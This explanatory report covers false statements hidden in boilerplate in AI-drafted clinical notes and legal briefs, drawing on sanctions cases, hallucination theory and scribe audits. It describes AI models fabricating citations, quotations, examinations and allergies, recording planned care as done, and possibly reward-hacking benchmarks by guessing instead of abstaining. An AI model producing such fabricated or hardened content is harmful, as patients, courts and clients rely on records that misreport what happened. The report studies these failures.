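# Errors Hidden in Boilerplate in AI-Drafted Clinical Notes and Legal Documents

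## Clinical notes, legal filings and the AI tools that draft them

A clinical note is a clinician's written record of one encounter with a patient, and a legal filing is a document that a party submits to a court. Both follow fixed forms and contain a good deal of boilerplate, standard wording or content that readers expect and seldom read closely. Doctors and lawyers now use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft much of this text. The drafts are fluent and correctly laid out, but some of their statements are false, and a false statement looks just like the true ones around it when it appears in the usual place and wording.

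Jose Saucedo learned from his medical notes that a clinic had recorded his July 2025 appointment. The clinic, part of the Sharp HealthCare group in San Diego, was using Abridge, an ambient scribe that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to edit and sign. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) describes the lawsuit Saucedo filed. He alleges that nobody told patients about the recording, but that the software still added a standard statement to their charts saying they "were advised" of it and "consented". Sharp would not comment on the pending case, so this is one side's account.

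In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 over a brief she had drafted largely or wholly with AI and had not checked. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) listed 16 fabricated quotations in the brief. One of them read: "Due process requires notice and an opportunity to be heard before sanctions are imposed." Few judges would pause over this sentence because it states ordinary law, but it does not appear in the decision Hersh cited for it.

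### The parts of a clinical note

A typical American note opens with the history of present illness, the patient's account of what is wrong and how it developed. The review of systems follows, listing the symptoms the patient reports or denies, organ by organ. The physical examination section records what the clinician saw, heard and felt, although auditors have found examinations recorded for telephone consultations. The note then gives results, such as blood tests and scans, and ends with the assessment and plan, which describes what the clinician thinks is wrong and what should happen next. Each section contains fields that someone is expected to fill in.

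Clinicians were already reusing text in these notes before AI. A template supplies the headings. A macro expands a few typed characters into a whole paragraph, often a complete normal examination ("lungs clear, heart sounds regular, abdomen soft"), and the clinician then changes whatever was abnormal. This saves a lot of typing, and most of the defaults are true for most patients. But an untouched default reads the same whether or not anyone listened to the patient's chest. Clinicians also copy text forward from earlier notes. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of scribe software in dentistry and wider healthcare, connects this habit with "note bloat".

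Notes written before AI tools were also incomplete. O'Kane and colleagues cite a finding from nursing that 50.5% of the patient problems staff discussed aloud never reached the written record. Any count of errors in AI drafts should be compared with that baseline.

### The parts of a legal brief

A brief is the written argument for or against a motion or an appeal. Its facts are specific to one dispute, but some passages recur from case to case. The standard-of-review paragraph states how much deference an appeals court owes the lower court's decision. The appeals court may consider a question afresh ("de novo") or step in only if the lower court abused its discretion. Lawyers reuse this paragraph from brief to brief with small changes. Hersh made a mistake about the standard of review when she cited a 1998 decision, *Edwards v. General Motors*, for the rule that appeals courts review certain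 sanctions de novo. *Edwards* does not mention de novo review.

Another recurring part is the settled proposition, a rule that nobody disputes, which the lawyer states and supports with a string of citations. The *Fletcher* opinion itself contains a similar example. After a sentence on how the district courts have borne the burden of AI errors, a footnote opens with "See, e.g.," and lists eleven decisions. A reader who already accepts the sentence has little reason to open any of them.

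Many courts also ask a party to attach a proposed order, which is the ruling the party wants, written as if by the judge and ready to sign. If the judge signs it unchanged, the party's wording becomes the court's. False citations have entered signed orders this way.

A US case citation is itself a small form with fields. Take the decision that made AI-invented cases widely known:

*Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 453 (S.D.N.Y. 2023)

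Mata is the plaintiff, and the airline Avianca is the defendant. The decision is in volume 678 of the Federal Supplement, third series, a "reporter" (a published series) of federal trial court decisions. It begins on page 443, and the passage the writer relies on is on page 453. The parentheses give the court (the Southern District of New York) and the year. For a decision outside the printed reporters, a lawyer may instead give a database number such as 2026 WL 315061. WL stands for Westlaw, a commercial legal database.

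A citation alone doesn't show whether the case exists. Mata's lawyers cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* with parties, a volume and a page, but the page belonged to a different case. People also make citation errors. The *Fletcher* opinion cites page 151 of *Mata* when describing *Varghese*, but *Mata* starts on page 443. The court presumably meant page 451.

### From consultation to signed note

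O'Kane and colleagues divide the process of turning a clinical conversation into a note in the patient's record into five steps. A microphone captures the conversation. Speech recognition software converts the audio into a transcript that marks who spoke. A language model turns the transcript into a draft note, and in some products it also draws on the patient's existing record. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the approved text goes into the record. In one comparison of products, the draft note for a 15-minute visit was ready in about a minute.

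Speech recognition can introduce errors before the language model does anything. In a test on dictated orthodontic records, one system turned an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes. Such systems also often drop or mistranscribe "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's whole answer in a consultation. Unlike speech recognition, the language model has to decide what matters clinically, which heading it belongs under, and what to leave out of the note.

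How the draft reaches the record varies. At the University of California, Irvine, the AI scribes produce separate drafts for the history, examination, results, and assessment and plan, and clinicians insert the ones they want. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 314 such drafts with the final text in a sample of notes that clinicians had edited. The drafts included 149 histories and 135 assessments and plans, but only 18 examinations and 12 sets of results. These counts don't show whether clinicians seldom insert the AI's examination text or insert it and seldom change it. Some edits change only a few words. An example in the team's coding scheme changes "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", which gives a twice-daily epilepsy drug a dose that a pharmacist can dispense.

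The recording is the best source for checking the note, but it may not be kept. Retention differs between products, and O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. UCSF Health, a Californian hospital system, tells patients that the recording is not part of the official medical record and that UCSF cannot give them a copy. Once the audio and transcript are gone, the note can be checked only against the clinician's and the patient's memories.

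### From prompt to filed brief

Lawyers can draft filings with a general chatbot or a specialised research tool. A lawyer using a chatbot describes the case and asks for an argument, and the chatbot writes the prose and citations together. Specialised tools first search a database of real decisions and write from what they retrieve, though UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* warns that they also produce false material. The lawyer revises the draft and should then cite-check it, which means opening each cited authority to confirm that it exists, that the quotation is correct and that the decision supports the proposition. The lawyer then signs and files the document.

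No lawyer knows every past case, as the legal researcher Damien Charlotin told the news agency AFP in *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), so even an expert has to look up a plausible citation to know that it is real. Unlike in medicine, anyone can do this check. Court decisions are public and remain available, so opposing counsel or a judge can repeat it years later.

The order of drafting and review matters because a review can't catch errors that the AI introduces in a later revision. In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a Louisiana case excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a lawyer named Wilkins had the AI model Claude write a brief and had a law clerk review it. The clerk found invented quotations. Wilkins then gave Claude the list of errors, told it to correct them, and filed the new version without reading it or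 having anyone check the new text against the cases. It contained more false quotations, and Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. fined him $1,000.

### What a signature affirms

The signer is the clinician, lawyer or judge who signs the document and answers for it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US federal insurance programme for older people, explains what a clinician's signature means in *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024). A scribe need not sign a note, and the treating clinician's signature indicates that the clinician "affirms the note adequately documents the care provided". According to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*, guidance dated July 2025 requires a clinician to sign to authenticate records that artificial intelligence or a dictation program has transcribed.

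"Adequately documents" is a fairly loose standard. A note could meet it and still contain a false line in the review of systems. CMS has stricter wording in a model statement that clinicians may use when a signature is missing or illegible. The clinician attests that the information is "true, accurate and complete" to the best of their knowledge, and acknowledges that falsifying or omitting a material fact may bring administrative, civil or criminal liability. These standards concern the review of Medicare claims. Malpractice law and licensing boards impose their own duties.

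For lawyers in the federal trial courts the governing text is Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11. Rule 11(a), which Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11* reproduces, requires at least one attorney of record to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper. Rule 11(b) sets out what a lawyer certifies by presenting the paper to the court:

- that its purpose is proper, and not, for example, to harass or delay;
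- that its legal contentions rest on existing law, or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law;
- that its factual contentions have evidentiary support, or will probably have it after further investigation;
- that its denials of fact have a basis in the evidence, or reasonably rest on belief or a lack of information.

The lawyer certifies these things to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". For AI drafts the inquiry is the important part, because an honest belief that the brief is accurate does not satisfy the rule if the lawyer never checked. Judge Edwards held in *Brooks* that Rule 11 requires lawyers at least to read the authorities they rely on. But lawyers often sign court papers without considering what signing means, as Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*.

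The Fifth Circuit once considered requiring filers to certify either that no generative AI was used in the document or that a human had checked the AI's text. It decided that the existing rules were enough. It later sanctioned Hersh, the only lawyer who had signed her brief, under the appellate rule on conduct "unbecoming a member of the bar" and under its inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process.

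A judge's signature gives an order legal force, and the order binds the parties until that judge or a higher court changes it. The judge does not certify anything under Rule 11 by signing it.

### Kinds of error

Audits of AI scribes sort errors by what went wrong in the note. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) used four classes. Medical residents and researchers read out scripts based on 11 real consultations while two commercial scribes ran, and the residents then searched the 44 resulting drafts for errors. They found 127, of which 88 were omissions. Errors involving legal authorities are usually divided into three classes, which Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, labels Fabricated, False Quotes and Misrepresented.

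| Document | Class | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note | Omission | Key information is missing | An ear examination with no mention of which ear |
| Clinical note | Addition | The draft has inappropriate or irrelevant extra information | A medicine for flare-ups, though the patient had not spoken of any recent ones |
| Clinical note | Wrong output | The information is incorrect | The draft links contrast dye to the wrong test |
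| Clinical note | Irrelevant or misplaced text | The statement is correct but does not suit the clinical context | Long passages on steroid injections that had no bearing on the visit |
| Legal filing | Invented case | No such decision exists | *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* |
| Legal filing | False quotation | The case is real, but the quoted words are not in it | "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices", under the name of *Cooter & Gell* |
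| Legal filing | Misstated holding | The case is real but did not decide what the lawyer claims | Hersh wrote that *Lewis v. Brown & Root* reversed a sanctions award, which it affirmed |

Two broader terms apply in both professions. A fabrication has no basis in the source, like *Varghese* or an examination that never took place. A misstatement has a source but reports it wrongly, like Hersh's account of *Lewis*. False quotations can be hard to classify because the invented words may state the law quite accurately. Hersh attributed a sentence to the Supreme Court's decision in *Fox v. Vice* saying that defendants may recover only the fees they would not have incurred but for the frivolous claim. The Court did hold that in slightly different words, so a reader who knows *Fox* would find nothing odd in the quotation, even though it is a fabrication. Elrod notes that AI errors now often take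 the form of false quotations and statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than cases that do not exist.

The legal list has no class for omissions. A brief can leave out a decision that hurts its side, but Charlotin collects rulings about false content, and an omitted case leaves no citation to check. The counts also vary. For the *Mata* filings, Elrod reports seven nonexistent cases, while Charlotin's entry lists ten under Fabricated and describes "at least six" in its text.

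### How many doctors and lawyers use these tools

A little under a third of American physicians use AI scribes or other AI documentation tools. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in January and February 2026, 28% used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, and 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. The two groups overlap to an unknown degree. Doximity, which runs a professional network for physicians, asked specifically about voice-based documentation tools such as scribes and found that 29% used them in January 2026, up from 20% in April 2025.

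Surveys of lawyers give higher numbers, but they usually measure whether lawyers use AI at work for anything. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) had more than 700 respondents. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) found that 70% of law-firm attorneys used AI weekly, mainly for research, correspondence, and creating and summarising documents. Both figures include lawyers who only use AI to summarise emails, so neither is the share who draft filings with it.

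The State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) reports that AI use among Texas attorneys rose from 30% to 62% in two years, most commonly for legal research. Of those who used AI, 63% used ChatGPT and 30% used Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular tool made for lawyers.

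## How a language model fills a field when it has no fact for it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on all the text so far, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. For an AI scribe, that text includes the transcript and the heading the model has just written. Most clinical notes list findings under the heading "Physical examination", and most of those findings are normal. If the clinician described the examination aloud, the transcript makes the right findings likely, but if the transcript has no examination in it, "lungs clear" may still be more likely than "not examined".

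The same happens in legal writing. In a brief, a citation nearly always follows a sentence such as "We review an award of sanctions for abuse of discretion", and a model can write one in the correct form even when it has no decision to cite.

### Why true training data still produces false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models would make such errors even if every sentence they learned from were true. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They begin with pretraining, the first stage of development, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Their proof links writing a statement to judging whether a given statement is valid.

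Any language model can do the judging in a crude way. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half plausible false ones picked at random. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. This classifier can go wrong by accepting a false statement, and then the model is also fairly likely to write it. Or it can reject a true one. A well-calibrated model writes low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text, but at that level there are far more false statements than true ones, so most of what it writes there is false. Adding the two together gives the bound:

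error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Both corrections are small for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones. Misspellings are rare because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn.

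How many facts are like birthdays? Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of items that turn up exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be one the sample doesn't contain at all. They call this share the singleton rate and show that, for arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

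where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. Suppose the training data held 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these were about people whose birthday appeared nowhere else. The singleton rate is 0.20. The second term is 2/364, or 0.005, and the third is about 145.5/10,000, or 0.015. A calibrated model would then give a false birthday in at least 18% of its answers to similar questions. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the bound drops to about 8%. The paper's rule of thumb, that 20% singletons mean at least 20% hallucinations, is therefore an approximation for very large collections.

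Court decisions also vary in how often they are cited. Opinions and textbooks cite the famous ones thousands of times, but a minor district court ruling may be cited in only one later opinion, so a model has little chance of learning its volume and page.

### Why later training leaves guessing in place

The bound applies to base models, the direct product of pretraining, and does not mean that a finished product has to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Developers train base models further, partly to reduce false statements. The second half of the argument concerns why this works only up to a point.

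Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model gets the best expected score by always guessing. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would average 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 points, and abstaining would be better unless the model was more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

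*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents a revised version of the argument. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got over three-quarters of them wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. The team also tested a safeguard on four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, in which the model generates two answers and abstains if it judges them inconsistent. The safeguard reduced errors but also reduced accuracy. When the prompt stated a scoring rule that gave credit for abstaining, the safeguard raised every model's score.

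That experiment shows that common scoring methods would penalize a developer for adopting the safeguard, but not that any developer has rejected such a safeguard for this reason.

The theory fits a chatbot inventing a case much better than a scribe inventing an examination. Answering a birthday question requires a fact the model could only have learned in training. A scribe works from a transcript, and today's findings for a new patient cannot be in its training data, so the singleton bound does not apply to them. Kalai and colleagues do discuss answers that contradict the prompt, but their example is a model miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which they attribute to a poor model rather than missing facts. They also exclude errors that nobody can judge from the prompt and response alone. That exclusion covers a chest examination carried out in silence, because the transcript would be the same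 whether or not it happened.

The scoring argument could apply to AI scribes if developers grade draft notes for completeness, because a blank section would lose marks and a plausible normal finding might not. Kalai and colleagues offer no evidence on how anyone grades scribes.

### Testing the form by itself

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what happens when only the answer format changes. Thirteen models were asked how people were reacting to social media posts. They saw the number of likes and replies but not the replies themselves, so they could not know the answer. The models answered first in prose, then in a form whose fields allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank, and finally in a form that required a sentiment, a list of themes and a representative quotation. The study measured how often the models invented a reaction.

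| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case because its prose answers almost always included a statement that there was nothing to report, while its answers in the required form never did. Haiku scored zero because it refused to fill in the form at all, which would look like a crash in a working product. Adding an "insufficient evidence" option solved the problem for GPT-5.5 but not for most of the other models. Explicitly telling the models not to infer sentiment made no difference for four of the six that received that instruction with the required form.

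Usman repeated the test with customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a value for the customer's sentiment, such as "frustrated", in all 20 tickets, but it never invented a customer quotation and wrote "no quote available" instead. It could write a disclaimer in the quotation field, which accepted free text, but had to choose the sentiment from a closed list. The examination section of a clinical note is usually free text too, so a model can write "not examined" there. The 100% figure is therefore probably a better guide to drop-down lists and coded fields than to narrative sections.

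Usman expects medical records to give the same result but has not tested them. There seems to be no published experiment that uses the same consultation and varies only whether the template requires an examination section. The closest comparison comes from an audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. One scribe wrote each note twice, using two templates, and the error rates were almost equal, at 0.447 and 0.461 verified findings per note. But the templates were not set up to isolate the effect of a compulsory section, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether requiring a section would increase fabrication.

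### From "yesterday" to a date

In one of those consultations the patient says the pain "started yesterday". The note has it "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026".

The history of present illness should record when a problem began, and "yesterday" is a poor entry for a record that someone may read three months later. Replacing it with a date is sensible but requires the date of the visit, which the transcript didn't contain. The scribe counted back from the day the auditors ran the consultation through the product. It entered an exact date that nobody had given, formatted like a date the patient had supplied.

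A scribe in a real clinic normally has the appointment date, so the same subtraction would usually give the right answer. Fox and colleagues accept that a scribe can legitimately do this, but they object to presenting the result as a stated fact. A later reader cannot tell whether the patient named the day or the software calculated it. Another note from the audit is harder to defend, because the patient said "last December" and the scribe wrote December 2025, a year that nobody mentioned and that conflicts with the patient's stated age.

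Whether a resolved date counts as an error depends on how much inference the auditor accepts. The study *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns that newer models tend to produce plausible but unverifiable content instead of outright inventions. According to Fox and colleagues, it also found that, in the same set of notes, the share with a flagged error fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reviewers treated clinically reasonable inference as supported.

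### Gaps, hedges and plans

The invented date is an example of gap-filling, where the model supplies a specific value when the field calls for one and the source doesn't have it. Fox and colleagues found more alarming examples. In one recording the patient's name was inaudible, and it appeared in the note as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In a consultation about chest pain, the answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note listed a definite aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who believed the note might withhold it.

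Hardening is different because the source does mention the matter, but the draft states it more strongly. A clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescriptions. In another consultation, the patient still had to arrange an ECG (a heart tracing) with reception, but the note recorded it as performed in clinic that day. Recording a planned step as done is easy to miss when, as here, the test, the patient and the reason for it are all correct. The next clinician may then see no need to arrange the ECG.

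The audit also found that one product had recorded a treatment the clinician had withdrawn. The clinician proposed a thumb spica, a type of splint, then said "not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm", but the product wrote "Thumb spica applied".

This report classes gap-filling as fabrication and hardening as misstatement, and the two need different checks. A reviewer can catch an invented aspirin allergy by searching the transcript and finding no patient who says they have one. A search for "ECG" will find a mention, so the reviewer has to read the sentence and notice its tense to see the error.

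The usual wording of clinical notes may explain hardening. Most notes describe finished visits, with tests done and drugs prescribed, so "ECG performed" is a more common line than "patient to ask reception about an ECG". This is a hypothesis, because Fox and colleagues examined what the products wrote, not how the models produced it.

### How a case that never existed looked real

*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the invented decision in *Mata v. Avianca*, was plausible in content as well as format. Like Mata's own case, it involved a person suing an airline. It was attributed to the Eleventh Circuit, a real federal appeals court. UNC Law Library points out that there is also a real *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, a 2008 decision from New York that has nothing to do with airlines.

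Looking up the cited page in the cited volume exposes the fake, because that page belongs to a different case. Searching by name is less reliable, since it may turn up the pharmaceutical company and lead a hurried reader to think the citation just has a typo. A full-text search would have been even less reliable for a few days in June 2023, after Judge Castel attached the fake opinion to the sanctions order as an appendix. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, both included the opinion's full text and added links to the citations inside it, some of which were also fake. Within days, both had replaced the text with an image.

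Charlotin told AFP that legal citations always have the same format, so it is easy for an AI "to follow a template and generate fake ones".

Language models are more likely to fabricate a citation when the prompt asks for citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about federal case law, science and medicine to 12 open-weight models under varied instructions. With a neutral prompt, the models trained further after pretraining fabricated a citation in about 34% of answers. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the figure rose to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%, so length explains just part of the increase. The effect was almost as large for case law as for the other two subjects.

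These percentages are higher than a lawyer should expect in ordinary use, because Naboulsi designed a third of the questions to have no correct citation. The study also left out closed commercial models. But its central comparison keeps each model fixed and changes only the request, so it is good evidence that models give more false citations when the request has a slot for one. When another prompt told the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of answers citing anything fell from 68% under the neutral prompt to 32% across all 12 models.

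The cause is less clear. Naboulsi tested whether training rewards models for looking well sourced, an idea similar to the scoring argument, and concluded "possibly, but not proven". Most of the rise in fabrication was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and before the later stages that reward preferred answers. The results could also be explained by models simply following the request for sources.

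### What a database search fixes

Specialised legal tools search for passages from real decisions and give them to the model before it drafts, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The model can copy a case name and citation from the retrieved text instead of composing them, so it is much less likely to invent a decision.

But the model still has to state what the decision held. The search selects cases on the same subject, and an opinion upholding a longer sentence uses much the same vocabulary as one overturning it. A brief also needs cases that help its side, so the words after a case name usually report a helpful holding. Kalai and colleagues note in their discussion of retrieval that the incentive to guess remains when the search returns nothing suitable.

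The best-known test of these products, *Hallucination-Free?* by Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025), found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. UNC Law Library and Naboulsi still cite these figures, which describe the products of that time. AFP reported in June 2026 that Charlotin's database suggests specialised tools are more reliable than general chatbots but still make things up. This evidence is more recent but weaker, because the database contains only errors that a court noticed and cannot show how many accurate filings each kind of tool produced.

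The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes in detail how a specialised tool can fail. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug-trafficking crimes and was appealing an increase in his sentence for playing a leading role. Steven Howe, his court-appointed lawyer, had a staff member upload documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, which wrote a first draft of the brief. Howe then worked on that draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file he submitted was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

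Every authority the judges questioned was real, but the brief contained three quotations that appeared in none of them. In one, the brief quoted the official commentary to the Sentencing Guidelines as saying that "mere presence or knowledge" was not enough to make someone a participant. The judges searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, which ruled out a simple mix-up between sources.

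The brief also misreported two precedents. In *United States v. Washington*, the court upheld an increase like Farris's, but the brief reported that the court had reversed it. The defendant did win in *United States v. Anthony*, but only because of how the trial court had counted for that increase, an issue irrelevant to Farris. The brief instead attributed the ruling to a lack of evidence that Anthony had directed or supervised anyone, which Anthony had conceded doing.

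Looking up the citations for *Washington* and *Anthony* would have confirmed that both cases existed and dealt with the right part of the Guidelines. Howe would have had to read them to learn that one went against the client and the other was decided on a different point. The opinion doesn't list the passages CoCounsel retrieved, so readers can't tell whether the tool found the correct text and misreported it or never had the relevant pages.

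The Sixth Circuit refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred the matter for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

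## What audits find wrong in AI-drafted clinical notes

The invented aspirin allergy and the ECG recorded before anyone had arranged it both come from an audit by Fox and colleagues. In the summer of 2026, they ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and confirmed at least one error in 177 of the 565 resulting notes (31.3%). This rate depends heavily on what counts as an error, as they showed by recounting with a looser standard.

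### How Fox and colleagues counted errors

The consultations involved no real patients. Fifty-seven are recordings of UK primary care clinicians talking to actors, and 45 are simulated American outpatient visits. The team wrote the other 40 and deliberately included details that scribes tend to mishandle in 30 of them. Two of the products, Scribes B and C, processed replayed audio. Scribe A received the transcript and produced two notes for each consultation, so it accounts for half of all the notes.

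Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then compared every note with its transcript twelve times. In each of the first eleven passes, it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or an omission, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It flagged 13,678 candidate errors and rated each one's importance. The 7,780 it rated lowest were dropped without further checking.

The remaining 5,898 candidates went to two reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each saw the whole note and transcript and was told to reject a candidate if rejecting it was at all defensible. Both reviewers kept 423 candidates, which counted as verified, and both rejected 4,663. A third model, GPT-5.4, decided the 812 on which they disagreed and upheld 195, for a total of 618 verified findings.

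The 618 findings include duplicates, because different passes could flag the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 separate errors, although a cruder way of matching duplicates gives between 352 and 529. Duplicates can't inflate the share of notes with at least one error, so 31.3% is the safer figure to quote. The errors were also concentrated. More than two-thirds of the notes had no verified findings, and the worst had 18.

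An error appeared in 21.3% of Scribe A's notes, 40.4% of Scribe B's and 42.3% of Scribe C's, but the comparison is not fair because Scribe A never had to recognise speech. The rate varied about as much with the source of the consultation. It was 43.4% for the UK recordings, 28.3% for the American ones and 18.3% for the scenarios with traps. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of consultations, and the traps do not explain why it was high.

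None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which probably caused errors that would not occur in a clinic. The products invented names and sexes as well as dates. A patient who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman" in Scribe C's note. Excluding the 93 findings about identity and the 44 about dates lowers the share of notes with an error by only a fifth, to 24.8%, because 140 of the 177 notes with errors had errors of other kinds. The rate for a scribe connected to the record could differ from 24.8%, since it might avoid other errors as well and might make new ones when the record and the conversation disagree.

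Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which candidates the models had kept. A physician on the team confirmed 20 of 21 verified findings, and Hannah Warren-Miell, a clinician with no other part in the study, confirmed 12 of 12. The samples also included 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. The models may have been much stricter than a doctor would be, or the clinicians, who rejected only one of the 46 items, may have tended to agree when asked to confirm a flagged error. The samples contained no deliberately false flags, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

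Composo, which builds commercial evaluation tools, ran the study in-house, so it has an interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. It published all 618 findings with the supporting transcript passages, along with its prompts and code. It did not name the products, and it withheld the notes' text because the products' terms of service differ on republishing it. An outsider can therefore rerun the method on any scribe but cannot reproduce the figures for the three products in the study.

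### Errors in the usual places

Fox and colleagues grouped similar findings together. The groups below are the ones in which the false entry looks most like an ordinary line of a note. Because findings overlap, the number of consultations better indicates how widespread each error was.

| Kind of error | Findings | Consultations | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy or medication entry missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | A, B, C |
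| Examination written up for a remote consultation | 42 | 10 | B, C |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A, B, C |
| Advice never given, or a denial of something nobody asked about | 20 | 8 | B, C |
| Swelling or redness recorded as denied | 16 | 4 | B, C |
| Options recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 | A, C |
| Unmeasured or garbled value entered as a vital sign | 13 | 4 | B, C |
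| Withdrawn splint recorded as applied | 11 | 1 | A, B |

In one telephone consultation, the clinician remarked that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C still wrote a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. In errors of this kind, the description usually comes from the history the patient gave, but putting it under an examination heading falsely implies that a clinician saw the rash. The 42 findings come from about 13 distinct errors. Fox and colleagues give no rate because they had no reliable record of how many of the other consultations were remote.

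In a similar error, Scribe C entered a temperature that a patient had taken at home among the vital signs, as if someone in the clinic had measured it, and changed it from 37°C to 13.7°C. The impossible number reveals the error, but a home reading copied correctly into the same field would look like any other temperature.

AI-drafted notes can also make an examination that took place look more normal than it was. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes, four commercial and one free. In a visit involving diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, the clinician observed that the patient was lethargic, a sign of altered mental status. One commercial scribe left out the lethargy, and the free one recorded the patient as alert, the usual entry for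 most patients.

Scribes also recorded symptoms as absent when they were present. In one American consultation in the 2026 audit, a patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but Scribe C wrote that the patient denied both. A false denial like this is unlikely to stand out, because a review of systems consists largely of denials.

Errors were most common in the medication list. A clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, adding "that's the full dose", but Scribe B recorded 500 mg up to four times daily, half that dose. Scribe C replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. It also changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to cetirizine, an antihistamine. Each of these errors put a real drug or a plausible dose in the right field. Other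 notes omitted the patient's allergy status, although the clinician had asked about it and was prescribing a drug.

Anderson and colleagues likewise found medication errors in all five products they tested, and these were the most common kind of error. Many seemed to come from speech recognition. Two products left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

Planned care recorded as completed care looks just as ordinary. This error and options recorded as prescriptions account for 46 findings. The models that graded severity marked 44 of these as critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change treatment or safety. The severity grades are approximate. The physician on the team graded four of 20 findings more severely than the models had, and Warren-Miell graded three of 12 less severely, but no grades differed by more than one step on the three-step scale.

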